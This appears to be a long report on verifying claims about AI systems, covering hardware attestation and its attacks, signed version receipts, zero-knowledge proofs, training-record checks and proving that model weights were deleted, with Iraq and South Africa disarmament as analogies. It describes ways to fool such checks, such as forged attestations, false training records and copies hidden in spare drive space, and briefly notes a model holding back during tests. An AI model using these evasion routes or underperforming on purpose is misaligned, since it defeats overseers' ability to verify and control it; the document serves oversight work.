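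Confidential computing need not slow a model down much. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown on one of Nvidia's main AI chips of below 7 per cent for most typical requests, and close to zero for large models and long texts. Some of them worked for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, but other people can repeat the measurement. Confidential computing is harder to arrange for the largest models, which run on many chips at once, because the connections between the chips also need protection.

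Chip security is a bigger problem. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Jalen Chuang and colleagues described a device they built for less than $1,000 and inserted between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors, then forged attestations with those keys. The attack also undermined Nvidia's protection, which relies on those processors. Intel and AMD say they did not design their protections to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the machine.

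That exception matters less for an ordinary customer, who mainly worries about other customers and remote hackers. But in a dispute about a hidden AI system, the developer is the party with a reason to cheat, and it often owns the building where the machine stands. An oversight body should therefore insist that the test run on a machine in neutral custody, or at least on one behind seals that its own inspectors check.

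Someone also has to read the marking code, because a valid signature shows only that the chip ran a program with a particular hash. If that program gives every model full marks, the chip will still sign the result.

### Attesting the version that answered

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a dated record of the model's version, its configuration and any retrieved documents.

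A developer could provide this by attaching a signed receipt to each answer. The receipt would contain the time, along with hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the user's request, any documents the system looked up, and the answer. If the developer later replaced the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the receipt would show which version a complaint was about. Testers could also have used such receipts to tell when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.

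The receipt is only as reliable as whatever signs it. If the developer's ordinary software signs it, the developer can't change its account later but can still name the wrong model at the start. If protected hardware signs it, a false receipt is harder to produce. In both cases the receipt contains only hashes, so someone has to keep the weights if investigators are to run that version again.

No law seems to require such receipts yet. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU's AI Act does not define version attestation as a forensic mechanism.

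### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston gave a physical example in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). An inspector wants to check that an object a state plans to dismantle is a real warhead, but the state will not let her learn how the warhead works.

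The inspector first needs a template, an object that both sides accept as a genuine warhead. The host state then fires neutrons through the template and through the object the inspector wants to check. A set of detectors behind each one counts the neutrons that get through. Dense material stops more neutrons than light material, so the raw counts would reveal the warhead's design.

The host prevents this by loading each detector with a secret starting count. Suppose 300 neutrons should reach the detector behind a dense part, and 700 the detector behind a lighter one. The host starts the first detector at 700 and the second at 300. If the object is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If somebody has replaced the dense part with lighter material, 700 neutrons get through, and the first detector ends at about 1,400. Neutron counts vary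 randomly, so the host adds matching variation to the starting counts to prevent the noise from revealing information about the design.

A dishonest host could choose starting counts to suit a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of detectors goes behind the template and which behind the object. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will put it behind the genuine template, where the totals will be wrong. After ten rounds with new detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024.

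The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method on steel and aluminium cubes and could tell different arrangements apart without recording what they looked like. No state is known to have used it on a real warhead.

The method shows only that the object matches the template. If the template is a dummy, a second dummy will pass the inspection. To avoid this, the inspector could pick the template at random from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with dummies. An AI inquiry has the same difficulty establishing that the file a developer submits is the model that was in use.

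### Zero-knowledge proofs about models

Running a model involves a long series of multiplications and additions, so a developer can prove mathematically that the calculations were done correctly. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model on a public question and publishes the answer with a proof. The proof shows that the developer knows weights that match the commitment and produce this answer to the question, without revealing anything else about the weights.

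The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that translates the model into a form suitable for proofs, but not the developer's hardware. The translation usually replaces the model's calculations with whole-number approximations, so the model in the proof may not behave exactly like the one in use.

Proofs of this kind have become much faster, but they are still slow. Published results include the following:

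| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds |
| *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | About 20 minutes |

These times come from different machines and methods, so they do not show which system is fastest. In the first case, the proof is under 200 kilobytes, and checking it is far quicker than making it.

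A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times as large as the one in the *zkLLM* test. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one proof would take about 19 hours. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, a Hugging Face transcript of two million tokens would need 1,000 proofs, or more than two years on one machine. Many machines could share the work, but an inquiry is unlikely to pay for this when checking a sample would cost less.

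Proving the result of a short test is more realistic. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues combined proofs of individual answers into a proof that a secret model had reached a stated score. A developer could use this to show that a committed model scored 73 per cent on a public set of questions, but the proof would not show whether the developer had trained the model on them.

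Zero-knowledge proofs can also apply to what a model found. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues proved that they knew inputs that triggered serious flaws in old versions of OpenSSL and FFmpeg, two widely used programs, without revealing the inputs. Anthropic's hashes would match even if the hidden files were empty, whereas such a proof would have shown in April that an attack worked. It would still have revealed which program was vulnerable, helping attackers know where to look, and it could not have shown whether Mythos or a person had found the flaw.

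### Re-running samples of a training record

Repeating part of a computation is usually a cheaper way to check it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this for training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between saves. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the earlier copy of the weights and checks that the result matches the later one. If the full training cost $100 million, repeating 1 per cent of it would cost about $1 million.

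The verifier has to see the weights and the training data, so a developer would probably allow this only on its own premises or on a machine that both sides trust. The developer also has to store the copies. A hundred copies of a model with a trillion weights would take about 200 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and several times more with the other numbers needed to resume training.

Repeating the same training run rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The verifier must therefore accept small differences, which a forger can exploit. Congyu Fang and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that an attacker could produce a false training record that passed the checks with much less work than real training.

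Researchers have proposed two partial remedies. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, describes a way to record how the first training run rounded its numbers so that a second run on a different type of chip gives identical results. The method worked for models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, describes a way to check training records. A model briefly remembers the text it has just seen, so if a saved copy predicts the text it supposedly processed last no better than other text, the record is probably false. Neither remedy has had a public trial on a model as large as those in the 2026 disputes.

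A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid showing anyone the data, but it is much further from practical use. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million weights.

### Checking that a model wrote a log

A verifier can also check whether a particular model produced a logged answer. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. If the log includes the seed, the starting number for the random choices, the verifier can run the same model on the same text and see whether it would pick the same tokens. Checking is much faster than generating the text because she can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time.

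Small rounding differences cause occasional mismatches here too, but using a different model causes many more. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in *DiFR* (2025) that 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model's output almost perfectly from that of a compressed version. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) instead stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its own tests, it detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision without error. Those tests covered particular kinds of substitution, and someone who knew the method might find one it misses.

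Random sampling is likely to detect widespread falsification of a log but will probably miss a single false entry. If a developer has altered 1 per cent of the log's segments, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the developer has altered only one segment out of 100,000, the chance is 0.3 per cent. An inquiry should therefore check every segment around the disputed act and use random sampling only for the rest.

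A successful check shows that the model wrote the text after reading the recorded input, but not that the input was true. An agent's transcript might include a server's reply of "access granted", and the model's next words might follow correctly from that reply, even if no such server existed. The inquiry needs the server's own logs to confirm the reply.

### From a file to an event

Checking the six claims in the statement "We had a dangerous autonomous system, it attacked someone, and we have deleted it" requires different tools, and each tool must be supplemented with ordinary evidence.

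| Claim | Most useful technical proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists, or existed | A dated commitment to the weights, with a later test of the same file | When the developer trained it, and whether it ever ran outside a test |
| It is the system described | Version attestation, or re-running logged outputs | Whether the logs come from the incident |
| It can do what the claimant says | An attested test, or a zero-knowledge proof of a score | What it could do with better supporting software, or if it held back during the test |
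| It did a particular act | Transcripts hashed as the agent worked, with the key parts re-run | What happened on the victim's computers |
| It acted without human direction | Hashed prompts and access records | Instructions through a channel that nobody logged |
| It is now gone | None; a hash can only identify a copy that somebody finds | Whether other copies exist |

A log entry might show that an engineer's account started an agent at 2.15am. A signature can make it almost certain that nobody has changed the entry since, but the entry would be just as genuine if a colleague had used her account. Once an inquiry has good reason to believe the entry is unaltered, most of the remaining doubt is about how it came to be recorded, which better cryptography will not resolve.

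Most of these tools also have to be in place before the incident. Attestation set up in August cannot show what a chip ran in July, and a hash made after a dispute began cannot show that a transcript existed before it. A developer that starts hashing its logs after an attack can show only that it has not changed them since it hashed them.

Re-running logged outputs is a partial exception. If a developer still has the weights, as OpenAI does with the Hugging Face prototype, an inquiry can test whether they produced the July transcripts. Even without the sampling seeds, it can compare the text's probability under the sealed model with its probability under a close relative. If the sealed model gives each token a probability that is on average 1 per cent higher, the likelihood ratio over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). The inquiry would have to rule out a substitute trained on those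 transcripts, though such a model would probably predict them suspiciously well.

The cheapest preparation is to hash every agent's log and send the combined hash to an outside body once an hour. A SHA-3-512 hash is 64 bytes, so a year of hourly hashes would take about half a megabyte. The hashes would reveal nothing about the agents' work. The developer would still have to store the full logs, which costs more.

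## Proving that a system was destroyed or never existed

A hash can identify a copy of a model that somebody finds, but it can't show that nobody has another copy. A developer that claims to have deleted a model could be making any of three claims:

- **This copy is gone.** Somebody erased a particular file from a particular machine.
- **Every copy is gone.** Nobody anywhere still has the weights.
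- **Nobody can readily rebuild it.** The data, code and staff knowledge that produced the model are also gone, or out of reach.

A witness can watch a developer erase one copy of a model, but it is much harder to confirm that no other copies remain, and any remaining copy works as well as the original. A model in commercial use runs on many machines, each with its own copy of the weights. There are also backups, versions saved during training, compressed versions, and copies held by cloud companies. Even a model with a trillion weights fits on a drive that an employee could carry out in a pocket.

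### Iraq's missing anthrax

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran the weapons programmes. He decided to declare only some of the chemical weapons and missiles, and to hide the biological programme completely.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reconstructed what happened next in *Biological Warfare*, a volume of its 2004 report. In late June 1991 Iraqi guards kept nuclear inspectors out of two sites and fired warning shots, but the inspectors still photographed undeclared equipment. The leadership panicked. Mahmud Bilal, a weapons scientist, said he was ordered by telephone to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours.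 He thought this was impossible, but his teams began neutralising the germs with chemicals and blowing up the casings in the desert.

Nobody had recorded which warheads contained which germs, and Iraq said it had destroyed most of its other documents. Until July 1995 it also denied having a biological weapons programme, and by then inspectors had overwhelming evidence of one. After Husayn Kamil defected the next month, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, but said it had destroyed them all in 1991.

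Inspectors tried to check this by comparing what Iraq had made with what it had destroyed. Iraq declared 8,445 litres of anthrax. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), by the UN commission that resumed inspections in November 2002, gives two estimates from earlier inspectors. Iraq's equipment could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and its unaccounted-for growth medium (food for the bacteria) was enough for 15,000 to 25,000. Both figures are for what Iraq could have made, so they didn't show that it had made more than it declared.

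Other evidence did contradict Iraq's declarations. Tests found anthrax in the remains of seven missile warheads, although Iraq had declared only five. A senior official then said that 16 warheads had contained anthrax and five had contained botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, reversing Iraq's earlier figures. Britain's Iraq Inquiry notes that the new figures contradicted three years of accounts from the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads.

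Iraq said it had destroyed its remaining anthrax at its Al Hakam factory in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC doubted this because it had information that Iraq had moved much of the anthrax elsewhere before the war, and it thought nobody would have brought it back to a factory that inspectors might visit any day. In March 2003 it reported a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres, which might still exist. According to Fox News (2015), Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had gone further the month before, telling the Security Council that the discrepancy was "evidence, not conjecture".

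The probable explanation came out after the invasion. Rihab Taha, who had run the bacterial programme, told interrogators that her staff had taken anthrax from Al Hakam to a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces in April 1991. Later that year they neutralised it and dumped it beside a barracks, The Washington Times (2005) reported. BioSpace's *Anthrax Dumped Near Saddam Palace* adds that she never told the inspectors because she feared angering Saddam.

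If Taha's account is true, UNMOVIC was right that Iraq's story was false, but the anthrax was gone anyway. Suppose an inspector gives a 50 per cent probability to the official story, 30 per cent to secret destruction somewhere else and 20 per cent to a hidden stock. If she then disproves the official story, the probability of a hidden stock doubles to 40 per cent, but secret destruction is still more likely, at 60 per cent. Iraq had reasons to lie in both cases, so she needs other evidence to choose between them.

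Interviews might have provided evidence that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. In a March 2003 statement (copy from the Acronym Institute), Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC, asked Iraq for the missing weapons or credible accounts of what had happened to them. Iraq had begun to name people who took part in the destruction. But inspectors obtained only 14 of the 54 private interviews they asked for, and left before they could question scientists who had helped to destroy anthrax (Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*). In February and March 2003, Iraq also dug up a site where it had destroyed biological bombs, which raised the number accounted for there from 24 to 128, out of 157 declared.

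### What the Iraq Survey Group could establish

The Iraq Survey Group had access to captured officials and could search the whole country. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. But the group lacked the evidence to document complete destruction, according to the key findings reprinted with *Regime Strategic Intent*. The group also recovered bacterial seed stocks that an Iraqi official had kept until 2003.

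A participant in the destruction said he had reported that three tanks of anthrax at a firing range were gone, but the log book of the officer in charge listed only two. Bilal said that parts of the third had turned up during the 2003 digging, but others who were there did not confirm it. A log book entry for the third tank, made on the day, could have settled the matter.

The best evidence that Iraq had kept no weapons may be a letter not meant for inspectors. After Husayn Kamil defected in August 1995, Husam Amin, who managed Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, wrote to Saddam's son Qusay listing secrets that Kamil might reveal. These included several undeclared activities and the false date Iraq had given for destroying its weapons, but no existing weapons. If Iraq had been hiding weapons, Amin would probably have listed them, unless he hadn't been told about them. He also had no reason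 to reassure Qusay falsely. The letter is therefore much stronger evidence of destruction than any of Iraq's public denials.

The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq planned to restart its biological weapons programme after 1996, but thought it could have set up an elementary one within a few weeks to a few months. Iraq's scientists still knew how to do the work, although the weapons were gone.

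### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa also destroyed its weapons in secret. President F. W. de Klerk announced on 24 March 1993 that his country had built and dismantled six nuclear devices (Pabian 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*). South Africa had also destroyed weapon components, drawings and software before the announcement, according to *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*. It had not mentioned the bombs during the first 16 months of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

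However, South Africa had declared its nuclear material. Dismantling a bomb leaves the uranium, which inspectors can weigh and compare with records of how much the country produced. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how IAEA teams compared the declared stock with operating records from the time and visited closed plants. After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team. South Africa invited the agency to every site connected with the programme (*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, 2023), and inspectors could question staff.

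In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former inspectors distinguish between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if everything on it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In South Africa, inspectors could test correctness by weighing the declared uranium, but to test completeness they had to reconstruct how much the plants had produced over their whole working lives. According to South African History Online, the IAEA said in 1995 that it was satisfied that the country's nuclear material was accounted for and that the weapons programme had ended.

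This accounting left some doubt, but it limited how much could be missing. If a country has made 500 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium and its accounts are accurate to 2 per cent, about 10 kilograms could be missing, while a simple bomb like South Africa's needed around 50. Iraq could not set a similar limit on its anthrax, because nobody can weigh germs that were neutralised and poured on the ground years earlier. Iraq suggested measuring what remained in the soil, but UNMOVIC was unsure that this would settle the question.

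South Africa's incentives also made its account easier to believe. De Klerk had chosen to give up the bombs and wanted other countries to know it. Iraq, by contrast, declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles in 1991 but admitted having biological weapons only after inspectors had gathered evidence of the programme and Husayn Kamil had defected. Inspectors therefore had good reason to suspect Iraq was still hiding something.

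An AI developer can be as open with inspectors as South Africa was, but inspectors can't account for model weights the way they accounted for South Africa's nuclear material. Copying a model uses up almost nothing, so they can't calculate from supplies how many copies should exist.

### A model that nobody trained

Training a model uses up time on specialised chips, which gives a developer a way to answer a rumour that it secretly trained a dangerous model.

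Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide about 876 million chip-hours a year. Inspectors check its records against electricity bills and the chips' usage logs. The records show 500 million chip-hours of declared training, 300 million of serving customers and 40 million of idle time, which leaves 36 million unexplained. A secret model that needed 20 million chip-hours could have been trained on these chips that year, but one that needed 50 million could not, unless some of the records are false.

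Like the missing growth medium in Iraq, the unexplained 36 million hours limit what the developer could have made but don't show that it made anything, since poor record-keeping would leave a similar gap. Inspectors also have to know about every chip, including any that the developer rents. The method works badly for a model that somebody stole or adapted from public weights, since adapting a model can take a small fraction of the computing power needed to train one.

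A specific rumour is easier to disprove than a vague one. If an employee says the company trained a model in a particular building in March, inspectors can check that building's records for March. They can't do that if the claim is only that the company has "something" hidden somewhere.

### Making a device prove that its memory is empty

For a single device, computer scientists have a stronger test than watching someone press delete. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed it for small computers such as those in cars and industrial machines. It works as follows:

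1. The inspector finds out how much writable memory the device has.
2. She sends it exactly that much random data, which the device has to store over everything it held before.
3. The last part of the data is a key. The device uses the key to compute a short fingerprint of all the data, and sends back the result.
4. The inspector does the same calculation on her own copy and compares the answers.

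Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps some old data has to discard the same amount of the inspector's random data. Suppose its memory holds 1,000 bits (ones and zeros) and it keeps 20 bits of an old program. It can store only 980 of the new bits and has to guess the other 20, so its chance of returning the right answer is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). The inspector sends the key for the fingerprint last because the device could otherwise compute the fingerprint as the data arrived, without storing the data.

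The proof works only if the fingerprint function is secure, the inspector knows the true size of the memory, and the device gets no outside help.

The true size of modern storage is hard to establish. Solid-state drives keep spare capacity that users can't see, often about 7 per cent, or 700 gigabytes on a ten-terabyte drive. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, takes up 500 gigabytes. An owner who rewrote the drive's internal software might therefore hide a usable copy in the spare space and still pass the test.

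*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) deals with devices that cheat by passing the inspector's data to an outside helper, which works out the answer for them. Researchers have proposed asking rapid questions and timing the replies, because a signal takes at least a millionth of a second to reach a helper 150 metres away and return. In a data centre the helper could be in the next rack, so the inspector should disconnect the machine and test it in a room she controls.

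If the owner doesn't need the drives, shredding them is simpler than securely erasing them. Secure erasure is more useful for servers that are too expensive to destroy. In both cases, the inspector learns only that a particular device no longer holds the model.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC's orders requiring several companies to delete models show how much proof a regulator asks for in practice. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of turning on face recognition without users' consent and keeping photos it had promised to delete. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' images.

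The order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users (Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021), so the company could not keep a model by arguing that most of its training data was lawful. Haislmaier and Sudentas thought the order seemed to be the first of its kind, but in 2019 the FTC had already ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data.

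A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also ordered the company to delete customers' images and any models derived from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. The FTC imposed similar requirements on the doorbell company Ring in 2023 and the software company Avast in 2024.

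Everalbum and Rite Aid each had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. The FTC can ask for more documents and seek penalties if a statement is false. But neither company's order appears to have required an outside expert to check that the models were gone. The independent assessments that Rite Aid had to pay for concerned its information security. A manager can also honestly swear that a company has deleted a model without knowing that an engineer still has a copy.

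Sworn statements are more reasonable for these models than for a dangerous one. Everalbum would have gained little from a face recognition model that it could not openly sell, but a model that breaks into computers is useful even to someone who never admits to having it.

The orders also did little to prevent rebuilding. LexBlog points out that a large company might collect new data and train a replacement within days or weeks. That is acceptable if the regulator wants to stop a company profiting from unlawfully obtained data, because a replacement trained on lawful data is allowed. But a replacement would defeat an order meant to remove a dangerous capability.

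### A workable procedure for destroying a model

A developer that wants others to believe it has destroyed a model should prepare before erasing anything:

1. **Agree on the evidence.** The developer and the oversight body write down what will count as proof. The Security Council required UNMOVIC to define Iraq's tasks precisely, partly so that inspectors could not keep adding demands, although UNMOVIC found it hard to list every acceptable kind of evidence.
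2. **Stop the model and list every copy.** The list should include backups, versions saved during training, compressed and adapted versions, and copies held by other companies. Inspectors make their own list from storage records, network logs, bills and private interviews, then compare the two.
3. **Keep a way to recognise the model.** This can be a sealed copy, if the model may be needed as evidence, or a fingerprint if keeping even one copy is too dangerous.
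4. **Erase the copies in front of witnesses.** They record each device's serial number, the time and who was present. Inspectors choose which devices to test and which to shred.
5. **Keep the records.** The developer preserves its training records, access logs and the names of everyone who handled the weights.
6. **Check again later.** Inspectors return without notice, and employees have a protected way to report a surviving copy.

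A hash alone is a poor way to recognise a model, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The custodian could also keep a random sample of one weight in every million. For a model with a trillion weights, the sample would take up about two megabytes. It would be useless for running the model, but it would probably still resemble the same weights in a compressed or slightly retrained version. Someone could defeat this check by rearranging the model's internal parts without changing its answers, so the custodian should also keep its answers to a few hundred unusual questions.

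Iraq most obviously missed the fifth step. UNMOVIC was still asking it for production records and better staff lists 12 years after the destruction. Iraq had named fewer than 132 experts for its whole chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's files listed more than 325 people at one establishment. According to the Iraq Survey Group, officials ordered staff in late 2002 to gather 16 boxes of documents about discrepancies so that the intelligence service could hide or get rid of them.

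Inspectors can estimate how many copies they have missed by using two teams that search separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 copies and the second finds 45, including 36 of the first team's 40. The second team has then found 90 per cent of the first team's copies. If it also found 90 per cent of all the copies, there are about 50. The teams have found 49 between them, so about one is probably missing. This method works for forgotten backups, which both teams have a similar chance of finding, but not for a copy that somebody hid from both of them.

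Later checks have the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden copy exists, and each visit has a 20 per cent chance of finding it if it does. Five visits that find nothing lower the probability to about 3.5 per cent. But if any hidden copy would be on a disconnected drive in an employee's attic, visits to the company's offices will never find it, and the probability stays at 10 per cent however many times the inspectors return.

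An oversight body should therefore report that the developer erased 49 identified copies, describe how it searched for others, and estimate the chance that one remains. It should not write that the model no longer exists. To estimate how long the erasure will delay the danger, it also has to consider whether the developer still has the training data, code and staff to rebuild the model, and how close other developers are to building something similar. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the trend suggests that destroying it in April 2026 might have delayed comparable models by only about seven months.

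A developer could make deletion much easier to prove by encrypting the weights as soon as training ends and keeping the key in a few tamper-resistant devices. Destroying those devices would make every encrypted copy useless, including copies nobody had listed, so inspectors would only have to account for the devices. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copied them from its memory then would not need the key.
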